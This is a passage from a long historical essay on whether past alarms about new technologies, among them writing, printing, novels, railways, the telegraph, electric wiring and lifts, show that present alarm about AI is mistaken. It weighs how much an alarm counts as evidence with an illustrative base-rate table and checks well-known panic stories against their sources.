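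The archive also records people who were wrong because they underestimated a technology. It includes a January 1987 headline, "Students flee field as computer 'fad fades'", and an article about Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak dismissing home computers. Anslow's column in Big Think's *Pessimists Archive* mentions a confident dismissal of flying machines that appeared nine weeks before the Wright brothers flew. In autumn 2026, Alexander accused the psychologist Steven Pinker of the same mistake in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He wrote that Pinker, who has called the archive "invaluable", had thought since 2019 that further gains in AI's intelligence were implausible, and had been wrong each time. Alexander was writing as Pinker's opponent, but anyone could fill a second archive with failed dismissals, and it would be as selective as the first.

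Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) offers a shorter list of failed predictions that civilisation would end, through nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation, global warming and now AI. The article concedes that each prediction "has its own internal reasoning" and needs a separate evaluation, but the list treats open questions as closed. Nuclear weapons still exist and the planet is still warming. These dangers have not destroyed civilisation so far, but that does not show that the people who feared them were wrong.

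### What an alarm is worth as evidence

Even with a complete and fair collection of past alarms, a sceptic would have to take one more step to conclude that alarm about AI is probably mistaken. The step is easier to see with numbers, which are purely illustrative. Suppose that 10 percent of new technologies are seriously dangerous. Suppose too that people raise an alarm about 90 percent of the dangerous ones and 60 percent of the harmless ones. Out of a thousand technologies, we would then expect:

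| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 540 | 360 | 900 |
| Total | 630 | 370 | 1,000 |

People raise 630 alarms, and 540 of them, or about 86 percent, are false. A collector in this imaginary world could fill a website with false alarms and truthfully say that alarms usually prove wrong. But 90 of the 630 technologies that cause alarm, or about 14 percent, are dangerous, compared with 10 percent of all technologies. An alarm should therefore make us slightly more worried, even though most alarms are false.

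Now suppose people raise an alarm about every new technology, as Andreessen says they do about every one that matters. Then all thousand cause alarm, a hundred of them are dangerous, and the chance of danger stays at 10 percent. The alarm is not evidence either way, so anyone who wants to know whether AI is dangerous has to examine AI itself.

Neither version makes alarm a sign of safety, because that would require people to raise alarms about a larger share of harmless technologies than of dangerous ones. If we swap the two rates, so that people are alarmed by 60 percent of the dangerous technologies and 90 percent of the harmless ones, the chance of danger after an alarm falls to about 7 percent. The claim that elite fear is a sign of progress depends on something like this. It may be true in some cases, since businesses do attack rivals whose products are better. But a better product can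 still be dangerous. Cars were better than horses for most journeys, and they have killed millions of people.

Much of the sceptics' case still holds. On the first set of numbers, a technology that causes alarm is still harmless six times out of seven, and someone who starts with a low estimate of the danger will end with a fairly low one. But sceptics can't treat the alarm itself as a reason to lower their estimate.

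An alarm's value as evidence also depends on what people are alarmed about. If they complain about every invention but seldom predict the end of civilisation, such a prediction is more informative than an ordinary complaint. An article in Palladium found no popular fear of technological apocalypse during the early Industrial Revolution, and only a faint parallel in the later worry that Britain's coal would run out. If that is right, such fears have not always accompanied invention, though the article also describes them as common in living memory.

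### Counting the alarms

The 60 and 90 percent in the example are invented because nobody knows the real figures. Some people who worry about AI have proposed a spreadsheet of past claims that a new technology would lead to catastrophe. It would record whether people working on the technology thought it was dangerous, and whether the claims would have stood up to scrutiny at the time. One suggested budget was up to $20,000 for about two months of work. Nobody appears to have completed such a dataset.

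The proposal's supporters could also choose cases that suit them, since they want it partly as an answer to sceptics. A fair dataset would have to include false alarms that resemble the fear of AI more closely than the fear of coffee does. In the early 2000s, for example, campaigners warned that tiny self-copying machines might run out of control and called for strict international limits on the research. Engineers never came close to building the machines, and the worry faded.

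Researchers could best guard against this kind of bias by choosing the technologies before looking for the alarms. They could take an existing list of important inventions, search the newspapers and scientific journals of the time for warnings about each one, and record what happened. The inventions that caused no alarm are as important as the others, because without them nobody can work out how often people worry about harmless things, however many clippings they collect.

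The closest thing to a count of false alarms concerns regulation. The European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (two volumes, 2001 and 2013) examines hazards such as asbestos and leaded petrol, where governments acted long after the first warnings. Critics of acting on early warnings reply that it leads governments to regulate things that turn out to be harmless, which they call false positives. Steffen Foss Hansen, Martin Krayer von Krauss and Joel Tickner tested that claim in a 2007 paper in *Risk Analysis*. They searched the literature and interviewed experts for cases that somebody had called a false positive, and found 88.

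They accepted only four of the cases as false alarms: the response to southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease; the 1976 American swine flu vaccinations; restrictions on the sweetener saccharin; and restrictions on irradiated food. Some of the other risks were real, some were scientifically unsettled, and some had never been regulated. Hansen and Tickner returned to the subject in the agency's second volume.

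The finding of four false positives in 88 cases does not show how often alarms are false. The researchers began with cases that critics had already called false, so their sample is no more random than Anslow's. They did not count unsettled risks as false positives, although some may turn out to be. Their definition also excluded alarms that never led to regulation, like many of those in the Pessimists Archive, however foolish they were. The result supports a narrower point, that lists of false alarms can contain many cases that were not false or are still unsettled.

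## Fears of writing, printing and novels

Lists of needless alarms often start with Socrates, who feared that writing would ruin memory. They then cite monks who hated the printing press, a scholar who thought there were too many books, and moralists who blamed a novel for a wave of suicides. These alarms are old enough for historians to know roughly what followed, but people have repeated them so often that some quotations are now inaccurate.

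### Plato on writing

In Plato's dialogue *Phaedrus*, written around 370 BC, Socrates tells a story about Theuth, an Egyptian god who invented arithmetic, astronomy, dice and letters. Theuth offers letters to King Thamus as an elixir that will make the Egyptians wiser and improve their memories. Thamus replies that an inventor is a poor judge of his own invention. He says people who trust in writing will stop exercising their memories, so Theuth has found "an elixir not of memory, but of reminding". Pupils will read a great deal without a teacher and seem wise while remaining mostly ignorant. Phaedrus teases Socrates for making up Egyptian stories.

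People who quote Plato's criticism of writing tend to leave out the story around it. The criticism comes from a character in a dialogue, which Plato published in writing. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* presents the king's words about forgetfulness as Socrates's own fear. Magid (2024), in *They Built What?!*, dates Socrates's complaint to 370 BC, almost thirty years after Socrates died. flyingpenguin's *Socrates Warned You About Dean Burnett Books* objects to a book that says Socrates "genuinely feared" writing.

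The correction is only partial, because Socrates then agrees with Thamus. He says that written words are useful only to remind someone of what he already knows. But his main complaint is that a text can't answer questions. He compares it to a painting, whose figures look alive but stay silent when anyone speaks to them. He makes the same complaint about rhapsodes, the professional reciters of poetry, who took no questions from the audience. Earlier in the dialogue he says that writing speeches is disgraceful only when it is done badly. His argument is narrower and better than the one in the lists, and most teachers would accept some of it.

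Nobody measured Greek memories before and after the alphabet, so the evidence about the king's prediction is anecdotal, though some of it supports him. Julius Caesar reported that the Druids of Gaul refused to write down their teachings, and guessed that they didn't want pupils to rely on writing and neglect their memories. He added that relying on writing usually has this effect. In the twentieth century the scholar Albert Lord, who recorded epic singers in Yugoslavia, found that singers who came to rely on fixed texts lost the ability to compose in performance.

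But the change was slow. In a dialogue by Xenophon, who also knew Socrates, a man says his father made him learn the whole of Homer by heart, even though Athenians could by then buy written copies. Medieval scholars had books but still trained their memories with elaborate techniques, as the historian Mary Carruthers has described. Memorising probably declined more because of cheap print and changes in schooling than because of the alphabet.

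Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, argue that writing "did not hollow out memory so much as externalize and extend it". They count Thamus's warning in *Phaedrus* among the predictions of mental decline that later proved false. They are right about the knowledge a society can store, but Thamus was talking about what a person remembers. He seems to have been right about that, since few people today can recite a long poem.

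### Printing

Filippo de Strata, a monk on the Venetian island of Murano, wrote a polemic against the printing press in the early 1470s and addressed it to the Doge, Venice's head of state. He complained that printers "basely flood the market" with anything sexually suggestive, so cheaply that everyone could buy it, and that even young girls were learning sin from Ovid. As Transformer points out, de Strata was also a scribe, and his monastery earned money from copying books by hand. He wrote that printers guzzled wine while the Italian writer "lives like a beast in a stall".

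He was right that printers sold cheap copies of Ovid and took work from scribes. The Doge ignored him, and by 1500 Venice was the largest centre of printing in Europe. Some scribes became printers. Peter Schoeffer, who had copied manuscripts in Paris, worked with Gutenberg and became one of the leading printers in Germany. Magid reports that scribes in Genoa petitioned against the press in 1474, and if they did, they too were protecting their income.

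Johannes Trithemius, the abbot of Sponheim in Germany, defended copying books by hand in *In Praise of Scribes*, which he wrote in 1492. He thought that copying kept monks from idleness and fixed holy texts in their minds. He also predicted that a book on parchment would last a thousand years, while a printed book on paper might last two hundred. His estimate for paper was far too low, as thousands of paper books from his lifetime survive in good condition. Trithemius collected printed books for his abbey and had *In Praise of Scribes* printed in 1494, though writers often present him as an enemy of printing.

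Neither man foresaw the largest effects of the press. The Catholic Church at first welcomed it, and some churchmen called it a "divine art", as Dickinson recounts. In 1517 Martin Luther wrote his Ninety-five Theses against the sale of indulgences, and printers in Leipzig, Nuremberg and Basel published them by the end of the year. The economist Jared Rubin estimated in 2014 that cities with a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1600. He used each city's distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg worked, to help separate the effect of the press from other advantages those cities had.

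Between the 1520s and 1648, the wars that accompanied the split between Catholics and Protestants killed millions. Printing was only one of the causes, along with dynastic rivalry, taxes and land. The Hussites of Bohemia had fought the Church from 1419 to 1434, before anyone in Europe had a printing press. There is good evidence that print helped Protestantism spread, but whether it made the wars worse is harder to tell because they had so many other causes.

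Printers also spread instructions for finding witches. Heinrich Kramer, a Dominican inquisitor, published the *Malleus Maleficarum* ("Hammer of Witches") in the 1480s, and it went through about thirty editions in two centuries. European courts executed roughly 40,000 to 60,000 people for witchcraft. In a 2024 study of 553 central European cities, the sociologists Kerice Doten-Snitker, Steven Pfaff and Yuan Hsiao found that cities were more likely to begin trials after printers nearby had published the book, and after neighbouring cities had begun trials. Most of the executions came between about 1560 and 1630, long after the book first appeared, so it can't be the whole explanation.

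De Strata had worried about pagan love poetry, but a member of a respected religious order wrote the witch-hunting manual. Trithemius even shared the manual's outlook, complaining in a 1508 treatise that there were too few inquisitors to deal with all the witches.

#### Censorship

Governments and the Church responded to print with controls that lasted much longer than the alarm. Popes required printers to get approval before they published. In 1559 Rome issued its first general Index of Prohibited Books, which the Church kept up until 1966. The English Crown had punished authors after publication, but by the time officials found a pamphlet, hundreds of copies were already in circulation. Dickinson explains that the Crown therefore licensed printers and had censors read books in advance. The Star Chamber, a royal court, enforced the rules, and in 1637 it ordered the pamphleteer William Prynne's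 ears cropped for the second time. Parliament let the licensing law lapse in 1695.

Dickinson sees these laws as a way for rulers to protect their own power in the name of the public good, and his evidence supports him. He is less convincing when he also treats them as a panicked reaction to the unknown. Like the kings who feared coffee houses, these rulers faced a real threat, and they understood it quite well. The press did help to break the Church's authority in half of Europe.

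LeCun passed on the example of the Ottoman Empire, which is supposed to show the harm done by banning print altogether. The historian Kathryn Schwartz argued in 2017 that the evidence for a ban is thin and comes largely from later European writers. Jewish printers were working in Constantinople by the 1490s, but Ottoman Muslims did not set up a press of their own until the 1720s. Historians still disagree about why, so the case is weak evidence about the effects of acting on fear.

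### Too many books

The Swiss naturalist Conrad Gessner complained about the number of books in the preface to his *Bibliotheca universalis* (1545). He was hardly against books, since the *Bibliotheca* tried to list every known work in Latin, Greek and Hebrew. Magid's list misdates the complaint to 1565, the year Gessner died, and misdescribes it as a worry that reading could be "confusing and harmful".

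The historian Ann Blair found in *Too Much to Know* (2010) that complaints about too many books are much older than printing. The Roman philosopher Seneca thought that a large number of books was a distraction. In the thirteenth century Vincent of Beauvais, a Dominican friar, complained that there were too many books and too little time and memory to take them in. Printing made the problem far worse, and by 1685 the French scholar Adrien Baillet feared that the growing mass of books would return Europe to barbarism.

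These writers usually offered a solution. Vincent complained in the prologue to an encyclopedia, Gessner in a catalogue, and Baillet in a guide to which books were worth reading, so their complaints were partly advertisements. The complaints also led scholars to useful ways of coping with the number of books, including alphabetical indexes, reference books, reviews and better methods of taking notes. Books really were abundant, as European printers produced more than ten million before 1500, and scholars had to give up hope of reading everything important.

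Later writers worried less about the number of books and more about how well people paid attention. In his essay "Civilization" (1836), the philosopher John Stuart Mill regretted the passing of the days when there were few books and people read them carefully. He thought loud and exaggerated writers now drowned out subtle ones. In 1899 Julian Ralph warned in the *Brooklyn Daily Eagle* that magazines would teach millions of Americans to "think like birds, in little broken thoughts", a condition he called "brain-rot". There is plenty of evidence that people had these worries but almost none about how well anyone concentrated in 1836 or 1899, so we can't say whether Mill and Ralph were right.

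### The reading fever

In the late eighteenth century, German clergymen, teachers and doctors complained of a "reading fever" in which people, especially women and the young, raced through novels for pleasure instead of rereading the Bible and a few improving books. The clergyman Johann Gottfried Hoche wrote in 1794 that the craze was as contagious as the yellow fever in Philadelphia. The bookseller Johann Georg Heinzmann called novel-reading in Germany and the French Revolution the most remarkable events of the age, and thought the two had developed together.

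British critics had similar worries. Dickinson, drawing on the literary historian Gary Kelly, writes that they feared novels would make women neglect their duties, inspire fantasies of social climbing and expose readers to subversive ideas. Most people expected to stay in the rank they were born to, and women had few choices about marriage, so a book that led readers to imagine another life could well seem dangerous.

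The critics exaggerated the size of the change. Rudolf Schenda, a historian of popular reading, estimated that only about a quarter of people in German-speaking Europe could read by 1800, and far fewer read novels regularly. Historians also dispute how sharply readers turned from studying a few books to skimming many. But the critics were right that more people were reading alone, for pleasure, and forming opinions their pastors had not approved. Within a century, teachers were assigning novels in school.

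#### *Werther*

The most serious accusation against novels was that they could drive readers to suicide. Johann Wolfgang von Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774) is about a young man who loves a woman promised to someone else and takes his own life. The book was a sensation, and young men copied its hero's blue coat and yellow waistcoat. Leipzig banned the costume within a year, according to Pessimists Archive's *The 1774 Novel Blamed for Youth Suicide*, which presents the novel as an early case of media being made a scapegoat.

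Critics of Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther* had some grounds for concern. Both Catholics and Protestants considered suicide a sin, and the novel consists mostly of the hero's own letters, so the reader follows his decision to kill himself in his own words. In 1777 newspapers reported the suicide of a 17-year-old in Kiel. One said the novel lay on his table beside a note asking for a burial like Werther's. Another said it knew of more such deaths but would spare the families, and proposed that somebody write a novel against suicide. Goethe had added a verse to the second edition in 1775 warning readers not to follow Werther's example. In 1814 he recalled that some of his friends had thought they must turn the poetry into reality.

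The evidence for an epidemic of imitative suicides is much weaker. A keyword search of digitised German, Austrian and Swiss newspapers since 1774 returns 7,473 articles, but only twelve, spread over almost 150 years, describe particular suicides as imitations of Werther. Historians have since rejected one of the best-known cases, that of a woman who died in Munich. In 1783 a writer in Leipzig wrote that everyone had expected young people to kill themselves over the book, but that as far as he knew, no one had killed himself over a woman as Werther did.

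Claims about the suicides caused by Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther* grew over time. In 1898 an Austrian newspaper asked how many thousands the novel had caused, and in 1915 another repeated the claim that it had caused more suicides than it had letters. No reliable suicide figures exist for the 1770s, so nobody can test whether suicides rose. Newspapers of the time may also have left some deaths unreported. The novel probably played a part in a few suicides, and the epidemic is probably mostly legend, though scholars still repeat it. *Anomie or Imitation?*, a study of suicide in 34 countries, states as fact that Werther's death increased real suicides in Europe.

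The sociologist David Phillips named the "Werther effect" in 1974, when he found that suicides in the United States rose after front-page reports of a suicide. He acknowledged that nobody had conclusively shown widespread imitation of Werther. Later research has confirmed the effect for news reports, but the findings for fiction are mixed. The novel's critics were therefore right that people can imitate a suicide they read about, but newspaper reports of the deaths may have been more dangerous than the novel. In 2019 the World Health Organization published advice for filmmakers on how to show suicide, after some researchers linked the Netflix series *13 Reasons Why* to a rise in suicides among young Americans, a finding that others disputed.

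### Correct predictions and rejected judgements

The second premise of the argument from past panics is that the alarm has usually proved wrong. Many of the predictions critics made about writing, printing and novels were accurate, but the critics were mostly wrong to think the changes were bad. People did come to rely on written reminders, buy indecent books cheaply, skim instead of studying, and get ideas from novels. Later generations approved of these changes. The writer Nicholas Carr, who worried in 2008 about the internet's effect on reading, thought that Socrates had been right about many of the effects of writing but too shortsighted to see the benefits.

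The later judgement is more trustworthy in some respects, because Thamus could not have known about libraries, modern science or the novel. But later generations are not impartial. They grew up with the new technology, learned the skills it made useful, and never had the skills it replaced. Someone who has never known a long poem by heart can't easily say what they have lost. The later judgement also leaves out the people whom courts burned as witches, who could not weigh the harm of the *Malleus* against the benefits of cheap books.

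Sceptics who cite Socrates to show that AI won't make students worse at thinking for themselves have a weaker case than they think, because memorising, the skill he was defending, probably did decline. They could still argue that people may be better off after giving up a skill, as most readers believe happened with memorising. To make that argument about AI, they would have to say which skill people are giving up and what they get in return.

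## Fears of railways, telegraphs and electricity

Railways and electric wires killed people, and officials and newspapers counted many of the dead. We can therefore compare what people feared with what happened more directly than we can for novels, where people disagreed over whether the change was a bad one. However, some of the most famous fears turn out to have been made up later.

### Speed and madness

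The Liverpool and Manchester Railway, the first line to run steam trains between two cities, had a fatal accident on its opening day, 15 September 1830. The politician William Huskisson fell onto the tracks during a stop, and an oncoming train crushed his leg. He died that evening. Fyfe's *On the Opening of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, 1830* finds that the event already showed the whole range of later attitudes to railways, including delight in their commercial promise, amazement at travelling at 25 miles an hour, and shock at the danger.

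Victorians also worried that speed itself could harm passengers, even without an accident. The historian Ralph Harrington writes in *The Neuroses of the Railway* that opponents saw railways as unnatural and at odds with the countryside, traditional communities, and the human mind and body. The worry about speed was older than trains: when the future Lord Campbell first took the coach from Scotland to London, friends advised him to rest for a day in York because the motion, at eight miles an hour, had supposedly killed several passengers by apoplexy.

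In the 1860s newspapers also wrote about "railway madmen", passengers supposedly driven insane by the motion of the train. History Facts' *People thought trains would cause "railway madmen"* describes an 1864 *New York Times* report about a man who became violent on an English train. Onlookers thought he had delirium tremens, a condition caused by alcohol withdrawal. But sensational stories in other papers persuaded readers that England had an epidemic of such cases, and some physicians warned that frequent jolting could damage the brain. The historian Milne-Smith calls these episodes "(micro) media panics" in *On the trail of madness*.

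Part of this fear was sensible. British carriages were divided into closed compartments with no corridor, so a passenger shut in with a violent stranger could not leave or call the guard until the next station. In July 1864 a robber murdered a banker, Thomas Briggs, in a compartment in London. An 1868 law required companies to give passengers a way to call for help on trains that ran more than twenty miles without stopping. The idea that speed caused insanity faded without any law, as people became used to trains.

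Several of the medical warnings in modern lists have no good source. In the best known, a college of Bavarian doctors supposedly announced in 1835, when the line from Nuremberg to Fürth opened, that steam travel would cause a frenzy called *delirium furiosum*. Gizmodo repeats this as fact. But *Über „fortschaffende Mechanik“ und „eiserne Kunststraßen“*, Deutinger's article for the Bavarian Academy of Sciences, calls the doctors' report "alleged" and says the trains ran at only 20 to 30 kilometres an hour. An anonymous website, When the World Shook, calls the story a fabrication and credits the German researcher Michael Schmalenstroer with tracing it.

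Another story is that the science lecturer Dionysius Lardner declared that passengers on fast trains would be unable to breathe. Hooniverse's *Thursday Trivia* reports that there is no record that he held this opinion. He was a popular target, and an old Scientific American article, *Scientific Men Misrepresented*, discusses a similar claim about him and steamships. The story that women's uteruses would fly out at 50 miles an hour comes from an interview with the anthropologist Genevieve Bell. IFLScience's *People once believed that women's uteruses would fly out on speeding trains* found no earlier source for the speed, but did find physicians who thought that a journey by boat or train could dislocate a woman's uterus. Genuine clippings can also mislead. One old newspaper item, reprinted in Jack the Ripper Tour's *Railway Mania*, reads like a joke. It quotes a gentleman who offered to bet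 that he could pick out recent train passengers on a Manchester street by their disordered minds.

Engineering, rather than any danger to the brain, limited train speeds. According to American Heritage's *Going Thirty*, few American passenger trains ran much above 30 miles an hour for most of the century, because the track and signalling were not good enough for the locomotives.

### Railway spine

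Doctors found it hard to assess passengers who walked away from a crash and fell ill days or weeks later. These passengers slept badly, dreamed of collisions and trembled, and some became paralysed or lost their memories. Charles Dickens survived an 1865 derailment at Staplehurst, Kent, that killed ten people. IanVisits' *How steam trains drove Victorians to acts of madness* describes how, two years later, his children saw him grip his seat, stare at the floor and sweat whenever the train crossed a set of points.

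Sufferers sued the railway companies, and the courts had to decide whether people with no visible injury were ill or pretending. In 1866 the London surgeon John Eric Erichsen published a book arguing that the shock of a crash caused spinal cord damage that nobody could see. Grant's *The rise and fall of railway spine* quotes his comparison with a dropped pocket watch, which usually keeps running if its glass breaks and usually stops if the glass stays whole. Opponents could not prove him wrong because nobody could examine a living patient's spinal cord. American courts cited him extensively.

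Another surgeon, Herbert Page, argued in 1883 that fright alone could produce the symptoms. He described a railway worker who collapsed because he believed a train had run over his foot, when the wheel had only taken off the heel of his boot. Davidson's *Herbert William Page and the railway spine controversy* recounts that Page worked for two railway companies and testified for them in compensation cases. He therefore had a reason to prefer a diagnosis without a physical injury, but he turned out to be closer to the truth. In 1895 the American neurologist Francis Dercum published autopsies of two patients who had suffered for years, and found no damage to the brain or spinal cord that could explain their symptoms. Erichsen came to accept that psychological causes played a part.

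Erichsen's theory of railway spine was wrong, but the patients had a real illness. Harrington, in *The Railway Accident*, suggests that systematic medical thinking about psychological trauma in the West began with railway spine, and Page's list of symptoms looks much like the modern definition of post-traumatic stress disorder.

### Collisions and couplings

By 1864 British railways were causing 36 deaths and 700 injuries a year, according to Grant. The public paid closest attention to collisions. Jones-Imhotep writes in *The Dangers of Systems* that people had thought of accidents as freak events, but by the 1860s had begun to fear that a large railway system made accidents inevitable.

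That fear was reasonable given how companies ran their trains. On many lines, signalmen sent each train a few minutes after the last, without knowing whether the earlier one had stopped further along the line. Under the safer "block" system, companies divided the line into sections, and signalmen used the electric telegraph to check that a section was empty before letting a train into it. Engineers had also designed better brakes. With automatic brakes, the driver holds the brakes off by keeping a vacuum or air pressure in a pipe that runs the length of the train. If the train breaks in two, the pipe opens and the brakes come on.

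Government inspectors recommended block signalling and automatic brakes for years, but some companies resisted the expense. On 12 June 1889 an excursion train full of children stalled on a hill near Armagh, in Ireland. The crew uncoupled the rear carriages, intending to come back for them. Because the brakes were not automatic, only a hand brake held the carriages, and they rolled back down the hill into the next train, which had left on the time-interval system. Google Arts & Culture's *Death, Danger and Disaster on the Early Railway* gives the toll as 80 dead and 260 injured. Within three months Parliament had made both improvements compulsory on passenger lines.

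No passenger died in a train accident on a British railway in 1901, though some died in falls from carriages and platforms. People made more than a billion journeys that year, roughly five times as many as in 1864. The year was a lucky one, since three crashes in 1906 killed about sixty people, but safety had still improved greatly. The fear of collisions faded partly because people adapted by reducing a real harm.

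The law does not deserve all the credit for safer railways. Most busy British lines already had block signalling by 1889, and American companies fitted air brakes to passenger trains without a national law requiring them. Dickinson argues that ordinary negligence rules are usually adequate for a new machine, and the threat of damages surely encouraged some companies to spend money on safety. But passengers had been suing railways for decades before the Armagh accident, and the train in that accident still had the wrong brakes.

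The public paid far less attention to railway workers than to passengers. More than 700 workers died in accidents in Britain in 1874, and several hundred a year were still dying just before the First World War. *Digital disasters*, a study of these accidents, argues that both people at the time and historians have concentrated on passengers, and *An element of danger* makes a similar point about the inspectors.

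In the United States the work was even more dangerous. To join two freight wagons, a brakeman stood between them as they came together, guided an iron link into a socket and dropped in a pin. Many lost fingers, and some were crushed to death. In 1873 Eli Janney patented a coupler that closed by itself, but railway companies exchanged wagons, so few wanted to pay for it until the others did. Lorenzo Coffin, an Iowa farmer, spent years campaigning for automatic couplers and brakes. In 1889 President Benjamin Harrison told Congress that railwaymen faced a peril "as great as that of a soldier in time of war".

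Coffin acted like a moral entrepreneur, but he was right about the danger. In the year to June 1893, coupling wagons killed 433 workers and injured about 11,000. Congress passed the Safety Appliance Act in March 1893, and companies had to comply by August 1900. In 1902, coupling killed fewer than 200 workers and injured about 3,000, although the railways employed some 300,000 more people.

### The telegraph

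The telegraph carried no risk of crashes, so fears about it centered on minds and manners. In 1858, the year of the first transatlantic cable, the *New York Times* complained that telegraphic news was superficial and "too fast for the truth". In 1868 the New York merchant W. E. Dodge described a businessman who could no longer finish his dinner in peace, because a telegram from London might arrive with an order to fill. In 1881 the neurologist George Beard listed the telegraph, steam power and the mental activity of women among the causes of "American nervousness".

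The most quoted critic of the telegraph is Henry David Thoreau, who wrote in *Walden* (1854) that Maine and Texas might have nothing important to communicate. Historical Blindness' *Raging Against the Machine* observes that he was doubting the telegraph's usefulness rather than warning of harm. That is true of the sentence people quote, but Thoreau went on to complain about gossip, saying that the first news through an Atlantic cable might be that a princess had whooping cough. Historical Blindness also corrects a story that a French crowd destroyed an early telegraph, which sent signals with movable arms on towers, because they feared the machine. The crowd thought royalists were using it to send messages to the imprisoned king.

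The critics were right that telegraph news would be short, quick and often trivial. It is much harder to say whether it made anyone nervous, since Beard was describing patients and guessing at causes. The telegraph's speed did do serious harm in diplomacy. In July 1870 the Prussian leader Otto von Bismarck shortened a telegram about a meeting between his king and the French ambassador so that it sounded like an insult, and released it to the press. France declared war within a week. Both governments had deeper reasons to fight, so the telegram probably hastened the war more than it caused it.

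No government tried to slow telegrams down. People got used to them, and the same wires let signalmen keep trains apart.

### The wires over New York

By the 1880s hundreds of telegraph, telephone and electric light wires hung above the streets of New York City. The street arc lamps needed thousands of volts, and companies often let the insulation rot. In 1884 New York State ordered large cities to bury their wires, but the companies delayed and New York City had too few underground channels for them.

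On 11 October 1889, John Feeks, a lineman for the telegraph company Western Union, was working high above a lunchtime crowd on what should have been low-voltage wires. Many blocks away, one of them had come into contact with a line carrying high-voltage alternating current. When Feeks took hold of the telegraph wire, the current entered his bare right hand and left through the steel studs of his boot. Thousands watched as his body hung burning in the wires. Five weeks later, *Terrible Fate*, a report in the small New Zealand paper Te Aroha News, described how his fellow lineman refused to go up after him.

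Mayor Hugh Grant ordered the high-voltage arc lights shut off and told the companies to repair or remove their wires, according to History News Network. The companies went to court, and in December judges allowed the city to start cutting down unsafe wires. Over the following years, companies moved most of Manhattan's wires underground.

*Letter from Harold P Brown to Thomas Alva Edison*, written eleven days after Feeks died, contains the fullest count of deaths from electric lighting. Brown, an engineer, had collected reports from newspapers and correspondents of 10 deaths in 1886, 19 in 1887 and 42 in 1888. He thought his list covered little more than half the true number, which would mean about 80 deaths in 1888. The Worcester Spy, a Massachusetts newspaper, reported that electric light wires were killing two or three men a week, a rate of more than 100 a year.

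These are small numbers for a country of about sixty million people. George Westinghouse, who had invented the railway air brake and now sold electrical equipment, replied to his critics that in 1888 New York's streetcars had killed 64 people and electricity had killed five. But few people had electric light yet, and deaths from electricity were doubling each year. Alarm about a danger growing that fast can be reasonable even while the total is small.

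### The campaign against alternating current

Brown was not neutral. Thomas Edison's company sold direct current, which flows one way, at a low voltage through buried cables, but could supply only customers within about a mile of the power station. Westinghouse sold alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second. It was cheaper to send over long distances because transformers can raise its voltage for transmission and lower it again at the customer's house.

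In June 1888 Brown wrote to the *New York Evening Post* accusing Westinghouse of putting profit before public safety, and then began working with Edison. Time's *The execution of William Kemmler* describes experiments at Edison's laboratory in which less than 300 volts of alternating current killed a dog that had survived 1,000 volts of direct current. Brown repeated the demonstration before an audience, killing a dog named Dash, and said that alternating current was fit only for "the dog pound, the slaughterhouse, and the state prison". Edison's supporters also killed calves and a horse.

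New York was looking for a more humane way to execute criminals, and Edison's allies made sure that the new electric chair would run on Westinghouse's alternating current, according to ABA Journal's *Aug. 6, 1890*. The state used the chair on that date to execute a murderer, William Kemmler. Opponents of alternating current could then tell householders that Westinghouse wanted to light their homes with the executioner's current. In August 1889, the *New York Sun* had printed letters, stolen from Brown's office, that exposed his dealings with the Edison company.

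Brown's claim was partly true. At the same voltage, alternating current of the kind used for lighting is more likely than direct current to stop the heart. But companies also used high-voltage direct current for arc lamps, and that killed people too. Brown told Edison that the arrival of alternating current had greatly increased the death rate, but he attributed only ten of the 18 deaths on his enclosed list outright to alternating current. The rest involved other currents or a current he didn't specify. The danger came from high voltage on badly insulated wires within reach of the public, whether the current was alternating or direct.

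In November 1889, a month after Feeks's death, Edison published an article saying he would like to prohibit alternating current entirely. He fits Andreessen's description of bootleggers, who use a safety scare to get rid of a competitor. Andreessen thinks bootleggers usually win, but Edison lost, and within a few years his own company was selling alternating current. New York made its streets safer by acting against unsafe wires, and banning alternating current would have helped much less. People who distrusted Brown because of who paid him would have been right about his remedy but missed the danger to linemen. The same problem arises in judging experts who warn about AI.

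The owners of a Coney Island amusement park decided to kill Topsy, a circus elephant, because she had become dangerous. Websites often claim that Edison electrocuted her to discredit Westinghouse, but Thomas A. Edison Papers' *Did Edison really electrocute Topsy the Elephant?* points out that she died in January 1903, more than a decade after the rivalry ended. The local power company bore Edison's name, but he did not run it, and by then it was using alternating current. The confusion probably comes from the title of a film that Edison's company made of her death.

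#### Codes and laboratories

Fire insurers, who had their own money at stake, did much of the work of making electricity safe. In the early 1880s, an insurance group found that fires had broken out within six months in 23 of 65 New England textile mills with electric light, and it drew up rules for wiring. In 1894 the engineer William Merrill opened a Chicago laboratory, later called Underwriters Laboratories, to test electrical products for insurers. Insurers, engineers and architects agreed on the first National Electrical Code in 1897, and cities adopted it as law.

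There was no national count of deaths from electric shocks in 1889, so we can't say how many lives burying the wires saved. Electricity still kills people, but the risk per unit used has fallen steeply since the mid-20th century. Around 1950, roughly a thousand Americans a year died from electric shocks, far more than on Brown's lists, because nearly everyone had electricity by then. In recent years the figure has been a few hundred, though the country uses more than ten times as much electricity as it did around 1950.

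Some people feared the safer parts of electrical systems, such as the switches. When workmen wired the White House in 1891, President Benjamin Harrison and his wife reportedly refused to touch the light switches and left them to the staff.

### Lifts

Passengers in early lifts were afraid that the rope would break. In 1854 Elisha Otis, a mechanic from Yonkers, stood on a raised platform at an exhibition in New York and had an assistant cut the rope. A spring pushed catches into the notched guide rails, and the platform stopped after a few inches. Dickinson describes the public as slow to be persuaded. The Haughwout department store installed a passenger lift in 1857 but removed it because customers wouldn't use it. Hotel guests were more willing, perhaps because they had luggage.

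Dickinson treats the laws that followed as an overreaction, though he concedes there was "genuine risk". Some of his examples support him. Minnesota required licensed lift attendants only in cities of more than 50,000 people, which suited the attendants' union. New York barred women from operating lifts before seven in the morning, and women complained that the real purpose was to give their jobs to men. But he also cites statutes requiring safety clutches and automatic doors, which addressed causes of fatal accidents. Otis's brake did nothing to stop people falling through an open door into an empty shaft, a common danger. Dickinson mentions a New York plaintiff who had fallen down a shaft this way and lost the case in 1880 because nobody could show how the door came to be open.

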